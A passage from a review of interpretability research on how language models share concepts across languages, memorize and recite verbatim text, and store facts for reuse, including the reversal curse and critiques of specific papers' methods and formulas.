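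Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange made the expected answer the most probable one in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so the model may represent numbers in another way. These results are good evidence that some concepts are reusable, but many representations could still be specific to particular questions.

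The word "France" appears in all of those prompts, so they test reuse across questions more than across wordings. Another prompt asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word was in the prompt. This also worked between languages. When a prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", replacing the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

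The model doesn't use these directions for every task. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It must therefore have another representation of the passage's language, which it uses for writing. Testing only one of these tasks would have given a misleading answer about whether the two languages' representations are interchangeable.

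Anthropic's researchers also recorded the state after prompts such as "Tell me about France", subtracted the average over other concepts, and split the result into a part made up of 16 of the new directions and a remainder. The first part had only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping only that part between concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Some advantage was expected, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output. Still, a gap this large shows why overall cosine similarity can be a poor guide to whether two states are interchangeable.

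Anthropic had also looked for shared processing across languages in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the intermediate steps by which the model turns a prompt into an answer. According to Willison's (2025) summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This is evidence that it reuses steps across languages, though its internal states could still differ between them.

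### Shared representations and different answers

If languages shared everything that matters, a model would answer a question equally well in all of them. Tamo and colleagues found otherwise in the two models whose middle-layer similarities they had measured. They gave each model multiple-choice exam questions and checked whether the answer was correct and whether it was in the right language:

| Model | Language of the instructions | Correct | In the right language |
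|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | Same as the question | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | English | 60.5% | 8.4% |
| Bloom-7.1B | Same as the question | 15.8% | 68.0% |
| Bloom-7.1B | English | 22.3% | 29.5% |

With English instructions, Qwen often gave the right answer in the wrong language. When the whole prompt was in one language, Bloom usually responded in that language but was rarely correct. Its middle-layer states for English and other languages still had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, although there is no baseline for unrelated questions. A model can therefore have very similar states for a question and its translation without being able to answer either.

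Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the last two layers of Qwen, using questions on business subjects. On exam questions from other subjects with English instructions, the share of answers in the right language rose from 8.4% to 99.6%, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.4%. The retraining could not have changed the similarity in the middle layers, because a layer's states for a given prompt don't depend on the layers above it, yet they present the unchanged similarity as evidence that shared meaning was left intact. Since the middle layers' states were the same before and after retraining, they must already have contained enough information for the model to answer in the right language. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because the retraining also included worked reasoning for exam questions.

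The last layers may not be the only cause of errors. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares languages using transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a model's internal computation with many units, called features, most of them inactive at any one time. It finds that languages converge on a shared space in the middle layers, regardless of how much of the training data is in English. But it attributes poor performance in other languages to several weaknesses, including faint features in the late layers and weaker clusters in the middle ones. Tokenizers also tend to favour English, so early layers have to use more of their processing to reassemble words in other languages.

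Even when a model represents a feature with the same direction in two languages, it can give different answers if the feature is weaker in one of them. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the correct answer's logit when the question is in English and 1 when it is in Hindi, while a wrong answer has a logit of 2 in both. If nothing else contributes, the model will favour the correct answer in English and the wrong one in Hindi.

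Patching could help locate the weakness. A researcher could take a question that a model answers correctly in English but not in Hindi, and copy the middle-layer states for its key words from the English version into the Hindi one. If the model then answered correctly in Hindi, the original Hindi states must have been missing something or representing it too weakly. If it still failed, the problem would more likely be in how later layers use those states, although states elsewhere in the Hindi prompt could also be responsible.

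## Does verbatim recitation run on token sequences or on abstract states?

Verbatim recitation depends on both token sequences and abstract states. Changing one word in a prompt can stop a model from reciting a passage, so particular tokens matter. But researchers who looked for a single hidden state containing a whole passage did not find one, and models seem to fill in part of the text using their general knowledge of language. A model can produce exact text without having stored all of it as a string. Hartmann and colleagues call verbatim text "the most direct and low-level form" of memorization, which describes the output well but not necessarily how the model stores the text.

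### Planting passages in a model

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts took partly trained versions of Pythia and continued training two copies of each on the original data, the Pile. In one copy's data, they replaced some of the text at regular intervals with new 256-token passages from web pages published after the Pile was collected. The other copy, the control, gives a good estimate of what the model could have predicted in these passages without training on them.

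The researchers also scrambled the tokens of each passage. All but one of the models tested memorized longer stretches of the originals than of the scrambled versions, whereas a model that only stored strings should memorize both about equally well. After one exposure, the 6.9B model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of an original passage and 5 of a scrambled one. Versions of Pythia from later in training also memorized more than earlier ones.

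These results suggest that knowledge of ordinary language makes text easier to memorize. But the models also memorized parts of the scrambled passages after repeated exposure. Grammar and meaning don't help with scrambled text, so a model that reproduces it must have stored something about the order of its tokens.

### Which hidden states trigger recall?

To find out what triggers recall, Huang and colleagues used activation patching on 50 planted passages in Pythia 160M. They gave the model a prompt and had it generate part of the memorized continuation. They then replaced the hidden state of one prompt token, at one layer, with the state from the same position and layer in a random text. If this changed the next token, that token depended on the original state.

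Many memorized tokens did not depend on any prompt states, and such dependence became less common as the recitation went on. The dependencies often followed grammar. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and a direct object on its verb. In passages without a clear structure, tokens depended more on rare words in the prompt. Most dependencies involved states from the middle layers.

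The paper's formula for the strength of this dependence seems to contain a mistake. If *p<sub>l</sub>* is the share of replacements at location *l* after which the model still produces the memorized token, the printed score is

$$d_t = 1 - \max_l p_l$$

Suppose replacing one state always prevents the token (*p* = 0) and replacing another never does (*p* = 1). The token depends on the prompt, but the formula gives a score of 0. Using the minimum instead of the maximum gives 1, which matches the paper's description.

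Huang and colleagues conclude that abstract states spread across many tokens trigger recall, and that no state in the prompt encodes the whole passage. They have good evidence that the prompt doesn't control every token, but a model that used only token sequences could produce the same result. Once it has recited "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four", those words are in the context and can cue "Privet Drive", regardless of the original prompt.

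The evidence that the states are abstract is weaker. A random text differs from the original in both wording and meaning, so substituting its state can't show which of the two recitation depends on. A better test would substitute a state from the same prompt with one word changed to a synonym. If the recitation continued, that exact word would not be essential to it.

The researchers did try synonyms when testing three published methods for removing memorized passages from GPT-Neo 125M. After applying each method, they prompted the model with altered versions of the original prompts. After one method, the original prompts recovered 19 tokens of the passage on average, while prompts with a similar word substituted recovered 31. This suggests that slightly different wordings can retrieve the same memorized passage. But the 31-token average counts only the best result from hundreds of variants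 of each prompt, so it would probably be higher even if synonyms had no special effect.

### Moving a memory between two models

Huang and colleagues also copied hidden states from the model that had seen the passages into the control model. They excluded the tokens that the control model could already predict, about a quarter of the total. Copying the last layer's states made the control model produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, so the two models' states are largely compatible. But copying states from any single layer almost never made it produce four memorized tokens in a row.

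This was inevitable for the last layer, because its states affect only the next prediction. Later tokens can use states copied into a lower layer, so those states could have carried a plan for the whole passage if the prompt states contained one. The copied states carried no such plan, which suggests that the model retrieves a passage gradually, using its weights at each step.

The researchers then tested how much of this work the control copy's own components could do. For each feed-forward block or attention layer, they compared the success rate when they copied over only the component's input with the rate when they also copied its output:

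$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>none</sub> is the success rate when they copied neither the input nor the output. If the rates were 40% for the input, 60% for the output and 10% for neither, *R* would be 0.6, meaning that the control copy's component would account for 60% of the effect, although it had never processed the passage in training.

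*R* was above 0.5 for most components, so most of the model processes a memorized passage much as it does other text. *R* was only about 0.3 for the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, which probably store more of the new information specific to the passage.

### Rare words in the prompt

Recitation also seems to depend on particular tokens. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied 442 paragraphs whose last 50 tokens GPT-Neo 125M could reproduce from the first 50. They replaced each prompt token in turn with a random one. In a notice about signing up for a newsletter, changing "email" cut the correct continuation from 50 tokens to 5, although the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt.

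This measure stops at the first error, so it can exaggerate the damage. One memorized continuation begins "three actions in your inbox every week". After a change to the prompt, the model wrote "03" in place of "three actions" and then recited the rest correctly, which would count as zero correct tokens. In other cases the model did lose the passage. Instead of a baseball trademark notice, it wrote a notice about "the Koehlers" and Yamaha in the same legal style.

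Most single-token changes disrupted the continuation less. On average, memorized continuations were harder to disrupt than non-memorized ones, so the typical memorized paragraph seems to depend strongly on a few words and only weakly on the rest.

Stoehr and colleagues linked these words to an attention head they label head 2 in layer 1. It attends mainly to rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe", and the correlation between a token's frequency rank and the attention it receives is −0.97. They suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by a "bag of its rare words" and use this to look up the rest. Such a signature would depend on which tokens appear but not on their order.

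The correlation covers all the paragraphs, including those the model has not memorized, so it describes what the head attends to in any text. The researchers identified the head mainly from gradients, which estimate how much a small change would affect the output, and patching experiments pointed to other components. A component can be associated with memorized text without being essential to reciting it, as with the probe direction that Rupa and Andy removed with little effect on recitation.

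The evidence for lower layers is more consistent. Stoehr and colleagues found that gradients for memorized paragraphs concentrate in lower layers. They could also make the model forget paragraphs by retraining only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) removed memorized text from Pythia by changing a small set of weights, mostly in lower layers.

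### Starting to recite and continuing

Starting a recitation and continuing it may involve different parts of a model. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, shortened prompts from memorized Wikipedia text until GPT-Neo 125M diverged from the original wording. At that point, whether the model recites depends on a single token. For example, after "Kim Woon-sung is a South Korean fencer", the training text has a full stop, but the model predicts "who".

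The researchers then swapped signals between pairs of prompts to find circuits, small sets of connections between the model's components that account for most of a behaviour. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, could make the model choose the memorized token. Another circuit of only 14 connections could stop a recitation. The larger circuit could also stop recitations, reducing the share of memorized tokens that the model chose from 97% to 12%, as much as the full model allowed. The smaller circuit had only 41% of the required effect when used to start a recitation.

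Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits for starting recitation can also maintain it, but circuits for maintaining it cannot start it. However, the larger starting circuit may only make the model more likely to end the sentence. The prompt about Kim is paired with "Seong Nak-gun is a South Korean sprinter", which the model has not memorized but also follows with a full stop. Copying signals from this prompt could have that effect, and the full stop would then complete the cue for recitation without the circuit having retrieved anything about Kim.

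The circuits for stopping recitation also worked on other kinds of text. The 14-connection circuit reduced the share of memorized tokens from 90.5% to 4.5% on general web text and from 77.6% to 10.2% on code. Restoring recitation was much harder. On web text, the main text reports that the share rose from 5.2% to 23.8%, but the appendix reports a rise to only 8.15%. Many kinds of disruption can stop a recitation, so stopping it is weak evidence of how the model stores the passage. The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from the paired prompts.

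Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit controls when recitation starts, while the passage is spread throughout the model. This would explain why a recitation can be easy to interrupt even though Stoehr and colleagues found that memorized text is hard to change. Both studies used the same small model, and the hypothesis needs testing in larger ones.

### How short can the prompt be?

Some language models can continue a memorized string without seeing most of it. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, Pythia and StarCoder often needed no more than 16 of the 32 prompt tokens. Larger models generally needed fewer, although Pythia and OLMo2 improved little between about 7 and 13 billion parameters.

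Recitation from a short cue doesn't show whether a model stores a passage as a token sequence or as abstract states. In either case, 16 tokens can easily identify one passage among billions.

The position of the memorized prefix may also matter. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, cites earlier work in which recall was strongest when the prefix was at the start of the context and weakened as it moved further from the start.

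*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) removes the requirement that the prompt come from the original text. Its method searches for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a passage exactly, then divides the passage's length by the prompt's length. In the simplest version, a ratio above 1 counts as memorization. For example, if the shortest prompt for a 40-token passage had 10 tokens, the ratio would be 4.

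However, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found prompts that passed this test for text published after the model's training data ended. One of them reused important words from the target. A search over prompts can therefore steer a model towards text it has never seen, so a short prompt alone does not prove memorization.

### Do some attention heads specialize in recitation?

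Chen and colleagues had found that noise disrupts memorized text more than other text, but that experiment couldn't locate the components responsible. They therefore removed attention heads one at a time. For each head, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, then let the model generate the sequence again. The printed formula for the head's importance is

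$$IM = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(p_n = t_n)$$

where *t<sub>n</sub>* is the original token at position *n* and *p<sub>n</sub>* is the token generated without the head. This gives the share of tokens that stay the same, so a head with no effect would get the highest possible score of 1. Yet Chen and colleagues describe a higher score as more important. In the appendix, they interpret a score of 0.15 as meaning that 15% of the tokens changed. They probably calculated 1 minus the printed formula. If they really used the formula as printed, their lists of important heads would contain the least important ones.

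They next compared the 20% of heads with the highest scores for different sequences and domains, such as GitHub code or web pages about travel. Their measure was the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. These are the results for OLMo3 32B, with the approximate share of each list that the overlap implies:

| Comparison | Jaccard overlap | Share of each list in common |
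|---|---|---|
| Two sequences from the same domain | 96.57% | 98% |
| Two different domains | 22.46% | 37% |
| Random choice of heads | 11.12% | 20% |

Two random lists that each contain 20% of the heads would share 4% of all heads and include 36% between them, which gives the random figure of 4/36, or 11.1%.

Chen and colleagues infer that larger models compress the memorization of each domain into dedicated heads. But they removed heads only while the models generated memorized sequences. The heads that matter for reciting code, for example, might matter just as much for writing code that the model has not memorized. Repeating the test on non-memorized sequences from each domain would distinguish recitation from general skill with that type of text.

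Ties could also have raised the overlap within domains. A 32-token sequence allows only 33 different scores, far fewer than the number of heads in a 32B model. If removing most heads changed nothing, many of the top 20% would have a score of 0, and breaking ties by a fixed head order would select the same heads each time. Ties would matter less for lists based on averages over thousands of sequences.

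In some models, a few heads were important in every domain. In OLMo3 32B, 1.37% of heads were, which is far above chance. Chen and colleagues think these heads may be crucial to memorization itself, but the models could need them for any fluent text. In Pythia 12B and the two larger StarCoder models, no head was important in every domain.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses verbatim memorization in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. If heads that contribute little to ordinary text help with recitation, that would be better evidence that they specialize in it than showing only that they matter for memorized text. But Huang and colleagues froze a model's attention heads and found that it could still memorize new passages. Attention may help a model recall a passage that is stored elsewhere.

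### Copying words and copying meanings

Copying text from a prompt is easier to study than recalling it from training, because researchers control the source. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models can copy text in two ways. For example, a model may have to copy the word "waxwing" from its prompt, where it is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". After the model writes "w", a token induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes that token more likely. A concept induction head attends to the last token, "wing", where the model is more likely to represent the whole word, and copies that representation.

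To identify concept heads, the researchers copied each head's output from a prompt where the word had appeared earlier into one where it hadn't. They did this at the position before the word begins, then measured the probability of its second token. A head that copies one token at a time should have little effect so far ahead. They then disabled each type of head by replacing its outputs with their averages over other text. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

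| Task | Without the main token heads | Without the main concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translating words or giving synonyms | Little change | Much worse |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model copied English words almost perfectly with either type of head disabled, so two different mechanisms can produce identical output. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B and OLMo2 7B, but disabling token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia 6.9B.

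When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked Llama 2 to copy a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, the model paraphrased it, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", dropping one phrase and moving another. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop more compactly. The concept heads' outputs also worked across languages. Copying them from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt for "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt made the model write the Chinese word for "child".

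In these tests, the model copies text that attention heads can access in the prompt, rather than recalling it from training. A model reciting a licence from memory has no earlier copy to attend to, so induction heads can't be where it stores the text. They could still help with repetitive passages, which are common in code and legal notices.

Researchers could use the same method to test what form a memory takes, by disabling the token heads while a model recites a passage from training. If the model began to paraphrase, it would have to represent the passage's meaning as well as its wording. If it kept reciting exactly, token induction would be unnecessary for recall. The passage should contain few repeated phrases, because otherwise disabling the heads might only interfere with copying from what the model has already written.

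### Does exact output mean that the model stored a string?

Models can complete some text verbatim even when that exact text was never in their training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models could still complete certain sequences after those sequences had been filtered out of the training data. One was a list of dates in December, which requires only counting. Another was a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. A model could assemble this list from other texts about the presidents, though it would have to know the facts and the format.

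Most passages are less predictable than a list of dates, but few are completely unpredictable. For example, a model that had memorized the invented sentence "The company, founded in 1987 by Anna Keller, makes garden furniture" would need to store "1987" and "Anna Keller", but could predict "by" from general knowledge of English. The stored information could be a string with gaps, or a set of details and a rough plan for arranging them. Either could produce the sentence word for word.

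Evidence from near-copies also suggests that memory need not come from a single intact string. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a sequence in a model's training data, with some tokens replaced, and measured memorization with a membership test. The test's AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.90 with no replacements, 0.87 with four, and 0.68 with about a third of the tokens replaced, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy. The model had therefore combined information from overlapping fragments, although these could themselves have been short strings.

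Continuous text may still matter for recitation. *Apertus* trained its models with Goldfish Loss, which excludes selected tokens from what the model learns to predict. The models did not recite planted books beyond the baseline level, even after 128 exposures. *Apertus* attributes this to breaks in the chain of tokens that recitation normally follows. These breaks should have mattered less if the models had known English well enough to fill every gap.

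Panwar, Weiss and colleagues offer a possible reason why strings and patterns are hard to separate in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*. They found that models memorized different parts of a mixed dataset in bursts, which suggests that a model first learns a pattern shared by the sequences in a part and then uses it to memorize each one. When text had little or no pattern, memorization could be delayed. A licence and a random code might therefore need very different amounts of token-by-token storage, even if a model recites both perfectly.

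Evidence of abstract states doesn't show that recitation uses concepts, either. Huang and colleagues call a state abstract when it encodes high-level features that many inputs could produce, such as a type of document or a grammatical structure. Such features are different from a reusable concept of what the passage describes. For example, a state could trigger the opening of *Harry Potter* from several slightly different prompts without helping the model answer where the Dursleys live.

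## Are facts stored so that they can be used in new questions?

A language model can use a stored fact to answer many new questions about the same subject if its training presented facts in enough different ways. But it usually can't use the fact in reverse. For example, a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, often can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although changes to its training can help. There is less evidence on whether models can combine two stored facts without writing out the steps.

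### How a model recalls a fact about a subject

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the answer. For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

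The first experiment blocked attention from the last position to the subject, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in lower layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

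Geva and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the subject's last token and looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they removed the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%. Removing attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. Early feed-forward blocks therefore supply most of what the state contains about the subject.

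Attention in the upper layers then extracts the answer. For 68% of the sentences given to GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the answer first. The answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so attention was selecting one fact from many rather than just passing on the state's top token.

This process is well suited to reuse. Because attention runs only backwards, the model must compute the state at "Cruise" before it reads which fact about the actor is needed. A state that contained only his mother's name would not help with most sentences about him.

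However, related words don't always correspond to facts about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Some of the facts may also be stored outside the subject's state. In 30% of the cases where attention supplied GPT-2's answer, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the answer. In those cases, the state might only need to identify the subject, and the head would supply the fact.

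### One relation for many subjects

A model could also reuse the relation, by applying the same procedure to every musician when it needs to name an instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a simple formula can approximate such a procedure:

$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Here *s* is the hidden state at the subject's last token in an earlier layer, and *o* is the last-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix *W<sub>r</sub>* and the vector *b<sub>r</sub>* are the same for every subject of relation *r*. To estimate *W<sub>r</sub>*, the researchers measured how small changes in *s* affect *o* in eight examples and averaged the results. The factor β corrects for the method's tendency to underestimate how much *o* changes.

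If the formula works, a map estimated from Miles Davis and seven other musicians should also give "tuba" for the tuba player Carol Jantsch. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the map recovered the model's answer for most subjects. For others, such as companies' chief executives, it often failed even though the model answered correctly.

Researchers can also use the maps to change the model's answers. To make the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, they used the map in reverse to calculate how the model's hidden state for Davis would have to change for the output to resemble the one for Cat Stevens. They report that such edits can control the model's output. This is better evidence that the model uses this information than a match between the map's predictions and the model's.

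A relation that works for many subjects doesn't necessarily work backwards. The map should take every trumpet player to "trumpet", so the answer alone can't identify the player. Even when each answer has only one subject, the map outputs a predicting state, whereas reading "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in a question produces a reading state. Nothing in the map links that reading state to her son, Tom Cruise.

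These results also bear on whether models store facts associatively or geometrically. Associative storage has a separate link for each fact, like a table with an entry for each person's mother. In geometric storage, the positions of vectors represent the relationships between things. For example, if the vectors for cities were arranged like a map, a model might be able to tell that Lyon is closer to Marseille than to Lille, even if no training text compared those distances.

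The linear maps are limited evidence of geometric storage because they worked much less well when Hernandez and colleagues applied them to the subjects' embeddings. Early layers must first add information to the embedding, and they could do so through separate associations. The researchers also tested only facts that GPT-J already got right, about half of their dataset. A stronger test would be to check whether the map gives correct answers for facts that the model never saw. This could work for regular relations, such as which country a city is in, but not for arbitrary ones, such as who a person's mother is.

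### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) tested models on reversed questions about invented people, whose facts the models could have learned only from the researchers' data. One group of facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts with 30 paraphrases of each, all in the same order. The researchers added a third group of facts in both orders, to help the models learn that such sentences can be reversed.

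After fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data, they tested it with wordings that it had not seen. These are the results for the largest version:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model could use facts when the wording was new, but not when the order of the name and description was reversed. The 50.0% score is partly due to the scoring method, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In a similar experiment with Llama models, accuracy was above 80% when the order matched training and below 7% when it didn't.

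A model might have learned a weak link in the reverse direction without being able to produce the name. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and the correct name had a slightly lower average log-probability in 11 of them. This could be because some of the random names came from the description-first facts, which had taught the model to write those names after descriptions. That would bias the test slightly against the correct name, but a strong reverse link should still have been visible.

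When the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples, every version of GPT-3 reversed it at least 96% of the time. The models can therefore do the logic, and the difficulty is in retrieving the fact from their weights.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is what training rewards. When a model learns to predict "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" after "Daphne Barrington", it may add information about the film to its representation of her name, but that training step doesn't reward it for adding her name to its representation of the film. This fits well with Geva and colleagues' finding that facts about a subject gather at the subject's name.

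They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named the right parent in 79% of cases, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it got 33% right, even though they asked ten times and counted a single correct answer as a success. GPT-4 had named the parent correctly in all of these pairs, so the gap is larger than comparing 79% with 33% suggests. This is still weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data put the parent first or the child first.

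Later studies found that the failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, was about 80% accurate on one reversed task, while Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington might become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". Training on both versions greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

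Both results suggest that transformers can store a link that can be used in either direction. But reverse training succeeds by showing the model both orders, so it doesn't teach the model to infer one from the other. Golovneva and colleagues explain that more data won't solve the problem, since most facts are rare and even a training set covering the whole internet would include many of them in only one order.

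The GPT-4 figure is from 2023 and is not a good guide to how often current models fail. The question about Tom Cruise's mother is also a poor test for them, because many texts about the research now state the fact in reverse. A test of a current model would need invented or obscure facts.

### Does a failed reversal show memory rather than reasoning?

Li and colleagues took the celebrity parent-child pairs as evidence of memory rather than reasoning, because models named the child far more often when the prompt already contained the question about the parent and the model's answer. Including that exchange raised GPT-3.5's correct answers from 248 to 673 out of 1,513.

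However, the earlier exchange contains the answer. A model that has just read "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" already has "Tom Cruise" in its prompt when asked to name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It could infer the answer from the exchange or copy the only other name available. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model can infer the relationship from the context, but they still treat the increase as evidence of memory.

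The result is compatible with a model that reasons well but can't retrieve the relevant fact. GPT-3.5 answered 755 of the parent questions correctly. If all 673 successes came from those pairs, it reversed 89% of the relationships it had just stated. The low score without context would then reflect a failure to retrieve the relationship, as in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues are probably right that a correct answer to the child question alone usually depends on having memorized that direction, but their comparison can't show that the model is unable to reason about the pair.

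Two further prompts could help explain the increase. The first would put the exchange about Tom Cruise's mother before a question about a child of Joy Vogelsang, whose son is Nicolas Cage. A model that answered "Tom Cruise" would be copying the name from the exchange. The second would put an exchange about Tom Cruise's occupation before the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. If the model answered correctly more often with this exchange than without it, his name alone might be enough for the model to recall who his mother is.

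Li and colleagues also conclude from the pairs that memorization depends on more than how often a name occurs. That is reasonable, but how often a name occurs is different from how often a fact appears in a particular order. Berglund and colleagues suspect that training data mentions the celebrity before the parent more often than the reverse, which would explain the gap even though both questions are about the same two people.

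### Varied wording makes facts usable

Real training data makes it hard to tell whether a model extracted a fact from a biography or was trained on a similar question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing biographies of 100,000 people. One six-sentence biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Most of these details are independent of each other, so a model couldn't infer her university from her birthplace.

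They trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. The test was to answer the same kinds of questions about the other half, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" The table includes figures from Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023):

| Training | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, then questions | 9.7% |
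| Five biographies per person with different wordings and shuffled sentences, then questions | Over 96.6% |
| One biography per person, mixed with questions from the start | 86.6% |

In the first case, the models could reproduce the biographies but could rarely use them to answer new questions. The 9.7% may include lucky guesses, since many of the companies were based in New York. Allen-Zhu and Li found that larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

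Probes suggest why. When the training data included varied biographies of a person, a nearly linear probe could read almost all of the person's details from the hidden states at their name. With only one biography, the information was spread over the other words of the text. To predict Anya's employer, the model could rely on everything before it, including her birthday and university. A question contains only her name, so most of that context is missing. If the sentences appear in a different order each time, any detail might come soon after the name, which makes it useful to link all of them to the name.

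Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training data and saw the location of the facts and the model's ability to answer questions change together. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, which may find information that the model does not use. It doesn't show whether the location causes the ability, but Geva and colleagues' experiments give an independent reason to think that it does. When they replaced the subject's state with one from an early layer, before it had gathered many attributes, attention supplied the answer up to 50% less often.

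Paraphrasing some facts can help a model use others that appear in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people in the training data, accuracy also rose considerably for those who had just one biography. The model seems to have learned a general way of attaching details to names. This may help explain how a model trained on the web can use a fact about an obscure person that appeared in few wordings, since it was also trained on thousands of differently worded texts about celebrities.

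Mixing questions into the biographies worked without paraphrasing, but the model learned differently. It first learned the answers to the questions in its training data, then linked them to the biographies, and only later could answer questions about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. They recommend including such questions early in training because adding them at the end may be too late.

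Varied wording does not always make facts usable in new questions. Berglund and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li also found a complete failure on reversed questions in models trained from scratch on varied data. Models similar to BERT, which learn by filling in blanks, could not extract facts even from varied biographies unless the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date.

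### Questions about who did what

In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained much worse results with varied wording. They fine-tuned ten models on 500 invented events, each described in ten ways. One event was "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake". They then gave the models new sentences to complete. One of these mentioned the director who pitched the film to Helen and Blake, and stopped just before the director's name.

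The models completed 76% to 87% of the training descriptions exactly but only 10% to 24% of the new sentences. When Ma and colleagues included 30% of the new sentences in training, accuracy on the rest was still only 16% to 31%. They conclude that the models rely on superficial memorization and don't understand the roles in an event.

The reversal problem may explain part of this failure too. The researchers split each description at its first verb and trained the model to produce the second part from the first. In at least seven of the nine published sample descriptions, the main person's name is in the first part. If only the second part counted toward the training loss, as is common in this kind of fine-tuning, the model was rarely trained to produce the name. Ma and colleagues argue that reversal can't be the whole explanation because their descriptions vary in order. That is fair, but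 reversal could still account for many of the errors.

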